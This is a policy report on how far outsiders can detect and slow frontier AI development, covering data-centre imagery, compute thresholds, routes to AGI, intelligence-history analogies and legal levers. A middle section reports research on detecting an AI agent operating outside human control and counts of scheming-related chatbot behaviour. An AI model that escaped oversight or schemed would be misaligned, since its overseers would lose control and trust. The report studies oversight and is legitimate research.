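If only six buildings are running, and OpenAI uses half their machines for two months at 25% of peak performance, a training run comes to about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 47 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If OpenAI uses every machine in all eight buildings for nine months at 45%, the run is about 1,000 times GPT-4's. The larger run is over 20 times the smaller, but the number of buildings accounts for a factor of only 1.3. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from decisions OpenAI makes inside the buildings, such as how many machines to use and for how long.

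Overhead images can also mislead about when a data centre opens. Buildings 3 and 4 appeared complete on 24 March 2026, although few cars were parked outside. A month later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch now estimates that buildings 3 and 4 opened around 23 May, two months after the image was taken. Someone relying on that image alone would have thought OpenAI had twice as much computing power there as it did.

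Estimates also go out of date quickly. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An estimate based on a year-old figure would therefore be too low by a factor of about 3.3.

### The half of the world that isn't on the map

Epoch estimates that on 6 November 2026 its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A year earlier it covered 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

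The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much capacity exists. Researchers can estimate how many chips manufacturers have sold, but not how many are already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. Even using those older totals, an unmapped 55% would equal six to nine sites the size of Abilene.

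Much of the missing capacity is probably in data centres under 100 MW, because large sites attract reporters and leave large footprints. Some of it may also be in buildings that Epoch's model can't analyse. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Permit records are patchy across the United States and often unavailable abroad.

The method can still work in less open countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses water vapour, parked cars and coloured fringes around the fans to judge which buildings are running at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The fringes appear because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, and a spinning blade moves in between. The entry estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, but it infers the type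 of chip and lists no user.

### When images contradict a company

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how far images can verify companies' claims. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch's database, compared images of a construction site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements.

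In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre, and images confirmed this. It said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. However, an image from 3 April showed bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April it had moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, which fitted the images much better.

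The study's other case is the Colossus site in Memphis, built by xAI (now SpaceXAI). The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. In this case, outsiders could count the turbines, compare the number with a legal limit and get the company to remove some.

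Both cases involve outdoor construction at a known address. The author found images less useful for finding an unknown data centre or for following a finished one, where little changes except the cars. Clouds can block the view, and recent high-resolution images can cost thousands of dollars each. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellites would reveal little about the number or type of chips. Epoch's work has partly answered this argument, usually by combining images with company statements and sales data.

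### What stays inside the buildings

The owner of a data centre may not be its user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor, as the user. A lab can also rent part of a site under a secret contract. An outsider who assigned each building to the company named on the permit would badly misjudge how much computing power several labs have.

It is also hard to tell whether the machines are training models or serving customers, because both use the same chips and cooling. An electricity company might see a difference, since customer demand rises and falls during the day while a long training run draws power more steadily, but satellite photographs don't show electricity use. One suggestion, published by the Federation, is to study thermal images, which might at least show how heavily a site is being used.

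Even if a site only trains models, the building would look the same whether the lab was doing one enormous run or many small ones. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs each month. A lab might use such a site to test dozens of new methods or to train one very large model.

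Outsiders have more trouble judging how good the resulting model is. Better methods or data can produce a stronger model from the same computing power, as DeepSeek showed when its models surprised many Western observers in early 2025. A failed training run also gives off as much heat as a successful one. Physical evidence is therefore most useful for setting an upper limit on the size of a training run. Outsiders can rule out a run on the scale of Abilene if a company has access to only 10,000 chips, but they can't conclude from access to 400,000 that it has a correspondingly strong model.

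### Looking for traces of the AI itself

Outsiders can also look for traces that AI systems leave online. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 experts in security, intelligence and AI to study whether open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect an AI system operating outside human control. Their question is narrower than how close a lab is to AGI, but their survey of what outsiders can see is relevant to both questions.

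What an outsider can see depends mainly on where the AI runs:

| Where the AI runs | What is visible from outside |
| --- | --- |
| Inside an organisation's own cloud system | Almost nothing, unless someone leaks a log or leaves a dashboard open |
| Inside software that a vendor sells to other firms | The vendor's general security record, but not the AI's activity |
| On a local machine that sends its reasoning to a cloud model | Connections to the model's provider, mixed with a great deal of ordinary traffic |
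| Entirely on someone's own hardware | Close to nothing |

The most informative records include the model's step-by-step activity, the requests it sends to other software and the workload of the chips. These stay with the lab, the cloud company or the customer. The experts thought that companies were very unlikely to share such data unless regulation required it.

Bollinger and colleagues see the most promise in watching traffic to the few companies that run frontier models, because an escaped agent that relied on such a model would have to connect to one of those companies. But the observer would need access to a network that carries the traffic, and would have to distinguish the agent from millions of legitimate users. The approach helps even less with a lab's internal model, whose traffic may never leave the lab's own network.

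They rate users' own records of chatbot behaviour as equally valuable evidence and easier to collect. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected over 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. Like public benchmarks, however, these records don't cover models the public hasn't used.

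Labs sometimes reveal internal models by accident. In March 2026, Anthropic left information about Claude Mythos Preview in an unsecured data store, and outsiders learned of the model's existence and abilities weeks before the company announced it. That discovery depended on luck, and another lab may be more careful.

When Bollinger and colleagues published their study in June, they noted that nobody had yet tested their methods against a confirmed loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, and the decisive evidence was in OpenAI's private records, as one would have expected from the study.

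### Hiring, departures and purchases

Staff movements are easier to follow than network traffic, because researchers announce new jobs and labs advertise vacancies. Interpreting these movements is much harder. A lab may hire fewer engineers because its AI has begun to do their work, or because it is short of money. Advertisements for chip designers or power engineers show what a company wants to build, usually years in advance.

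Departures are just as ambiguous. A researcher who believes AGI is six months away has good reason to stay and take part, and perhaps equally good reason to resign in protest. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, press reports of a breakthrough called Q* led some outsiders to suspect that the company was close to AGI. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about the safety or pace of the company's work. Q* does seem to have been a real advance, since later reports connected it with the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, but the dismissal was poor evidence of how large an advance it was.

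What people say when they leave a lab can be more useful than the fact that they left. If ten people leave with only vague warnings, the lab may be close to AGI, or it may just be an unpleasant place to work.

Purchases are stronger evidence because they are expensive to fake. Epoch puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, and few companies would spend that much to mislead a rival. A large order shows that a company expects to need the chips, but it might need them to serve customers rather than to train models.

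Cancelled orders are easy to misread too. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 MW site. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere, but an observer might have concluded that the company was losing confidence.

Buyers can also rent chips or get them through intermediaries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which would require suppliers to identify their buyers. Tracking chips this way would need new rules or an agreement between states.

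A halt in publication is now a weak sign at most leading labs, because they had already stopped publishing much of their important research. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. A halt would be a stronger sign at a university group or a company that still publishes freely, particularly if several researchers stopped publishing on the same subject at once.

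### The record of intelligence services

Besides these public signs, governments can use spies and intercepted messages. Their record of assessing secret weapons programmes is mixed, and it is the closest thing to a test of how well outsiders can judge a hidden project.

| Case | Estimate | What was true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American bomb project, 1942 | Flyorov: the Americans are secretly working on a bomb | They were, and tested one in July 1945 |
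| German bomb project, 1942 | Many Allied scientists: Germany may be level or ahead | Germany gave up on a wartime bomb that year and never built a working reactor |
| First Soviet bomb, 1949 | CIA: mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949 |
| Iraqi nuclear programme, 1990 | Most American estimates: five to ten years from a bomb | Perhaps one to three years, on later estimates |
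| Iraqi nuclear programme, 2002 | US intelligence: Iraq has restarted its programme and could make its own bomb by 2007 to 2009 | Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 |

Georgy Flyorov, the Soviet physicist who noticed the missing papers on fission, had been looking for responses to his own work. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves.

His inference was correct partly because of when he made it. American physicists had begun withholding papers in 1940 to keep them from Germany, well before their government committed to building a bomb. Someone who had drawn the same conclusion from the silence in 1940 would have raised a false alarm. He also couldn't have told from the silence that a bomb was three years away. By the end of 1941, Soviet spies had obtained better evidence, a secret British report on how to make one.

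The Allies feared a German atomic bomb because they knew Germany had the scientists and materials to attempt one. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, and the country had the physicist Werner Heisenberg, uranium from occupied Czechoslovakia and heavy water from Norway. With few sources inside the German programme, Allied scientists assumed that it was moving as fast as it could. In fact, German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept the research small. British intelligence doubted the threat by early 1944, but the Americans remained worried until November, when a team following their armies captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then, the false alarm had helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

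Unlike wartime Germany, leading AI labs openly say they want to build AGI, so outsiders don't have to guess whether they are trying. Outsiders are more likely to repeat the mistake made about Germany when judging a government that owns many chips, because those chips could be used to train a frontier model or to recommend videos and scan medical images.

In 1949 the CIA made the opposite error and thought the Soviet Union was further from an atomic bomb than it was. Its analysts had almost no sources inside the Soviet project, so they based their forecast on how long the American project had taken and on an estimate of Soviet uranium that was too low. They also didn't know how much time the Soviets had saved by getting the design of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. On 20 September, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the agency repeated its forecast,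 although an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion.

An analyst who estimates when a lab will reach AGI by counting its chips and extending past trends could pick too late a date. The count might be too low, or the lab might have found or stolen a method that needs fewer chips.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site but checked only the material Iraq had declared. Elsewhere, Iraq was enriching uranium with electromagnetic separators, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts were mostly looking for more modern equipment. American planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than 20. The equivalent in AI would be a regulator who examines every model a lab declares while the lab trains another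 at a site unknown to outsiders.

That missed warning contributed to the false alarm of 2002, because analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. Iraq had secretly destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, kept poor records and obstructed inspectors, so analysts interpreted missing evidence as successful concealment. They also believed that aluminium tubes Iraq was buying for rockets were parts for uranium centrifuges, although experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. Inspectors who returned in late 2002 found no sign of a revived programme, but the invasion went ahead.

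This kind of mistake would be even easier to make with AI. Few buyers need such tubes, but thousands of ordinary businesses buy AI chips. A lab that refuses to let outsiders in may be hiding a breakthrough, or just protecting trade secrets, as any company would.

We can't calculate an error rate from these five cases, because historians and commissions of inquiry concentrate on dramatic failures, and successful estimates often stay secret. The cases show that estimates erred in both directions, and that a good human source could reveal more than extensive indirect analysis. While the CIA was estimating uranium supplies, the Soviet Union already had the design of the American bomb from spies. AI labs are exposed to similar spying. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working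 with Chinese companies.

In some respects AI labs should be easier to watch than weapons programmes. Unlike a state bomb project, they sell products, court investors and employ people who move between competitors. But an atomic test leaves evidence that can be detected from abroad. American aircraft found radioactive dust within a week of the 1949 Soviet test, so the CIA soon learned that its forecast had been wrong. A successful training run produces no similar signal, and an analyst who had wrongly forecast AGI for 2030 might still believe that forecast long after a lab had built AGI.

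Theft also matters more in AI than it did with the atomic bomb. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union needed several years to build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief who copies a finished model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. A state that already had the chips could catch up within days, without building anything a satellite could photograph.

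## How do the many possible routes to AGI limit monitoring?

Counting chips and buildings works best on a lab that tries to reach AGI by training ever larger models. But a lab might instead find a more efficient training method, give a trained model more computing time per answer, link many modest systems together, or abandon today's designs. Outsiders who look for only one kind of evidence can miss a project that takes a different route.

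| Route | What it needs | What outsiders might see | Who would miss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger training runs | Hundreds of thousands of chips and the power to run them | Buildings, permits and chip orders | Customers and benchmark trackers, until the lab releases the model |
| Better algorithms and data | Skilled researchers and chips for experiments | Papers, if the lab publishes, and better or cheaper models after release | Satellite analysts, and regulators with a fixed compute threshold |
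| More computing at the time of use | A capable model and many chips to run it | Busy data centres, which look the same when they serve customers | Regulators who count only training compute |
| Training spread over many sites | Linked data centres, or hundreds of volunteers' computers | Separate sites, or a public appeal for volunteers | Analysts who assess each site alone |
| Many cooperating agents | Existing models and software that divides up the work | Traffic between agents, visible mainly to the companies that host them | Evaluators who test one model at a time |
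| A new architecture | An idea and enough chips to test it | Perhaps a paper, or several experts joining one company | Almost everyone outside the lab, until it builds a large version |
| Brain emulation | Detailed brain scans and computers to simulate them | Specialised microscopes and years of published neuroscience | Watchers who follow only AI companies |
| Brain-inspired designs | An idea from neuroscience and chips to test it | As little as for any new architecture | Almost everyone outside the lab |

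### Which routes specialists expect

Surveys rarely ask researchers to give each route a probability, so the evidence is patchy. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of the 475 respondents were academics, and they answered before the release of GPT-5. Labs' spending on data centres suggests that they have more faith in scaling, although they also need data centres to serve customers and run experiments.

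Some prominent researchers are betting on new ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling. Yann LeCun left Meta around the same time to start a company that builds models of the physical world.

Specialists have long disagreed about brain emulation. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. Among respondents from AGI conferences, 46% included whole brain emulation in their answers, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did. Language models have since advanced much faster than brain simulation, so emulation now looks even less likely to come first.

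These routes can also be combined. Leading labs already train larger models, improve their methods and use more computing at the time of use.

### How quickly a compute threshold erodes

A compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. It becomes less useful as methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

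compute needed = compute needed today / gᵗ

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and this requirement falls by a factor of *g* per unit of time. The capability will need only 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth as much, when *gᵗ* = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln *g*.

Researchers disagree widely about *g*. A 2024 study of 231 language models found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, or fallen almost threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for that halving time as 4.5 to 14.3 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a sixfold yearly gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might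 Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

| Yearly gain | Source | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 2024 study, rounded | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 |

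A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 17,000 H100-equivalents at the speed and efficiency assumed for Abilene. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 170, or about 20 ordinary AI servers, which a university or mid-sized company could rent. A regulator could lower the threshold to cover such runs, but would then have to supervise far more developers, most of them harmless.

### Why the estimates differ so much

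The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while the MIRI analysis also includes later training. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Later developers have an advantage because they know the goal is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. The 60-fold figure therefore suggests how soon others might copy an AGI, but it is a poor guide to how soon a lab will build the first one.

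Missing data also limits monitoring. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no training-compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems he studied, including all those released in 2026. Researchers therefore have to fit their trends mostly to older or openly released models.

The results also depend heavily on small statistical choices. Ho and colleagues use the formula:

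yearly efficiency gain = e^(Δb/k)

Here *k* is how much a model's capability score rises with the logarithm of training compute when its methods stay the same, and Δ*b* is the yearly rise in the score that compute doesn't explain. Their average values, 0.168 and 0.297, give a gain of about sixfold. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. One family alone gives a fourfold gain and another gives a 20-fold gain. The results differ this much because *k* is in the exponent. The full range of estimates for the gain is 1-fold to 50-fold.

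For each level of capability, MIRI drew a line through the models that reached it with record-low compute, to estimate how fast the compute needed falls. The estimates range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some lines rest on just two models. In the comments on the full post, a critic argued that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks.

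Across all the studies Epoch AI collected, the error bars for how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A hundredfold fall would take 48 years at the slowest rate and about ten months at the fastest. A regulator can't plan around a range that wide, and would do better to retest regularly how much compute a worrying capability needs.

Outsiders can also watch released models for a sudden change in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in speed within two to three months. But their method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

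### The case that compute will stay necessary

Much of the measured progress in algorithms may depend on having a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

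They found a larger effect when they compared the transformer, the architecture behind most leading language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. When they extrapolated to larger scales, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones, so a developer with 170 chips can't count on the same efficiency gains as a large lab.

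Epoch AI points out that this conclusion relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested models with fewer than 30 million adjustable weights and did not themselves measure gains from better data. Even if their finding holds, a small developer can still benefit from a large lab's spending through distillation.

Inventing new methods takes computing power too, because researchers have to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists possible ways around this limit, including more efficient experiments and better predictions from small ones. A lab with more chips could use these shortcuts too and apply what it learns at a larger scale.

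The first AGI will probably come from an organisation with a lot of compute, which outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing. Later developers may need much less, so outsiders could easily miss them.

### More computing at the time of use

A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that current training thresholds don't count this extra computation. Two models could fall under the same threshold even if one lab runs its model for a second per question and the other for a week.

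*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computing to train a model can cut the computing it needs per answer by a factor of ten. If the trade also works in reverse, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, or perhaps even 10²⁴, could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using ten times as much computing per answer.

A lab could make this change overnight in a data centre that outsiders had already mapped, and the building would look no different. But as Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window*, only owners of large clusters could reach a dangerous level of capability this way if it takes a huge amount of computing. Inspectors who already monitored those clusters could extend their checks to how people use finished models.

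### Training across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres that are far apart, while in decentralised training, a community pools its own computers without a central organisation.

Large companies already train single models across several data centres. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, and Google with Gemini 1.5. Typically, each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, then the sites combine their updates. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a 10 GW run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

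Each site in that design would draw at least 300 MW, so satellite analysts could probably find them all. But they might not realise that the sites were training a single model. If they treated the 23 sites as separate projects, they would underestimate the size of the run by a factor of more than ten. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, and to spread out mainly at the largest scales.

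The sites may not need special cables either. According to ZDNet Korea's *구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부*, Google DeepMind announced in April 2026 that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is slow by data-centre standards.

Decentralised projects are much smaller. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional data centre. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens was broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of its size. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

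That is about 44 times less than GPT-4 used, and many of today's models have used far more than GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the compute used by such projects had grown about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier training, but concluded that they were unlikely to catch up this decade. Volunteers are therefore unlikely to build the first AGI. But Covenant-72B already used about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP in the threshold example. If a dangerous capability came to require a hundred times less compute, a volunteer network might reach it.

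So far these projects have been easy to find because they recruit contributors in public and publish their results. A private network would leave fewer clues.

### AGI from many agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. In its example, one agent finds company filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes the summary. With enough specialists, such a group might handle most tasks that people do. The paper calls this "highly plausible" but doesn't estimate its probability.

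An evaluator could test every agent in the group and correctly conclude that none was close to AGI, even if the group as a whole was. There might also be no clear moment when the group became AGI. Its abilities could grow gradually as people added agents, or jump when somebody installed better coordinating software. Neither change would require training a new model.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. Companies that host the agents could do this, but most outsiders could not, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

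### New architectures and copied brains

A new architecture can begin with very little hardware. In 2017, Google researchers trained the larger version of the original transformer in three and a half days on eight chips. Neither satellite images nor electricity records could have revealed the training run. Outsiders learned about the architecture because Google published a paper, but labs are now more secretive.

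People who hear about a new design may still underrate it. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so small tests would have made it look useful rather than revolutionary. Watchers would probably get another chance to notice a design's importance when a lab trained a large version, though they might not if it needed dramatically less compute, which Barnett considers speculative. He also notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them without anyone noticing.

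Brain emulation would be harder to hide because it would need a large scanning effort, which neuroscientists would probably notice years before the project succeeded. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, or 600,000 times as many, and a simulation would also need to reproduce how each cell behaves. A brain-inspired design might borrow only one principle, such as how animals keep learning throughout life, and need no scanning.

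### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need fewer chips. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

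DeepSeek had published most of the warning signs itself. In February 2024 it described GRPO, the method it later used to train R1 to reason. In May it released V2, whose low price started a price war among Chinese AI companies. It previewed a reasoning model on 20 November. On 26 December it released V3, the model it built R1 on, along with a detailed technical report.

The most quoted number in the affair also came from the report. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek valued at $2 an hour, or $5.576 million in total. The company said this left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000. Many news stories still compared the $5.6 million with American labs' entire budgets.

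V3 was still efficient to train, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses V3 as an example in discussing whether AI can advance without more compute.

Investors, politicians and much of the press were surprised. People who followed Chinese AI closely had less reason to be, and ChinaTalk had published a long profile of the company in November. In February 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the reaction "a bit overhyped" because compute still mattered. In issue 398 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, he also pointed out that Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, had built a reasoning model nearly as good.

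DeepSeek's progress surprised outsiders mainly because they overlooked public evidence. Anyone could have read the V3 report a month before Nvidia's shares fell, but only because DeepSeek chose to publish it. The company trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which need only a few megawatts, far below the scale at which satellite analysts usually find data centres. If DeepSeek had kept its work secret, outsiders would have lacked the evidence to see its progress.

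### Labs with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence gives outsiders much less information. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

Outsiders know that the company had raised about $3 billion by 2025, that it uses Google's AI chips, and that Gross left for Meta that summer. They can read its job advertisements and Sutskever's interviews. In November 2025 he estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and said that the company might change its plan not to release anything early. None of this shows what its models can do. Without a public model, there are no benchmark scores to follow and no users to report surprising behaviour. Satellite images don't help much either, because a company that rents chips has no data centres of its own to photograph.

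Its funding limits its compute only loosely. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency assumed for Abilene, $1 billion would rent enough H100-class chips for about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 60 times what GPT-4 took, so outsiders can't rule out a very large training run from its funding alone. Evidence of a small run wouldn't be very reassuring either, because Sutskever is looking for new ideas rather than relying on scale.

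Outsiders can correct their view of OpenAI every few months, when it releases a model, but they could be wrong about Safe Superintelligence for years. Those most likely to notice a breakthrough there are its staff, its investors and perhaps Google, which supplies its chips and competes with it.

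## What lawful means do outsiders have to slow or stop a project?

Outsiders have several lawful ways to get information, delay construction or punish a broken promise, but very few ways to halt training. The public record shows no case of an outsider forcing a frontier lab to stop training a general-purpose model. The nearest case came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw a model it had released three days earlier.

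Stopping a model is easier before it has been trained. Barnett points out that a lab may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. A government also couldn't confirm that a lab had deleted every copy, since the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Powers that begin at release therefore miss the stage when control is easiest.

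| Means | Who can use it | What triggers it | How fast it acts | Does it reach an unreleased model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A suspected breach, or an alert from its scientific panel | Probably weeks to months | Barely |
| State transparency laws | State officials | A safety incident, a false statement or a broken safety plan | Reports within days, penalties much later | Yes for information, no for a halt |
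| Embedded evaluators | Experts the lab admits | Whatever they find | Weeks | Yes, but they can only advise |
| Whistleblowing | Staff | Reasonable belief in a danger or a breach | Days, if people believe it | Yes |
| White House accord | The companies and their auditors | The companies' own promises | Unclear | Possibly, but nobody can enforce it |
| Investigations and lawsuits | Regulators, legislators, injured parties | Suspected law-breaking or harm | Usually months or years | Yes for documents, rarely for a halt |
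| Chip export controls | US Department of Commerce | A judgement about national security | At once for sales, years for capability | Only by limiting the chips for future models |
| Export order on a model | US Department of Commerce | A judgement about national security | The same day | Possibly, by excluding foreign staff |
| Power and building permits | Local and state authorities, residents | Pollution, noise, water or land use | Months to years | Only by delaying future models |
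| Staff letters and protest | Employees and the public | Anything they object to | Unpredictable | Yes, if managers give way |

### What European and state officials can order

The European Commission has the strongest standing powers. The EU's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, but those rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

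Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, so officials may hear of a model before customers do. But most of the Act's duties apply only once the company puts the model on the European market, and the Act exempts research before that point. Legal scholars dispute how far it covers a model that a lab uses only internally. The Act also gives a lab that finds the rules burdensome an incentive to keep its best model internal, because it can avoid many of them that way.

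California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal models. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety plan, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. However, the lab writes the summary, and the office can't order the lab to stop anything.

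The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 minutes. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act had a similar ban on risky releases, but it was removed before the final version. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee the companies. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. State laws like these face federal opposition because President Trump ordered the Justice Department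 in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules that conflict with his policy.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

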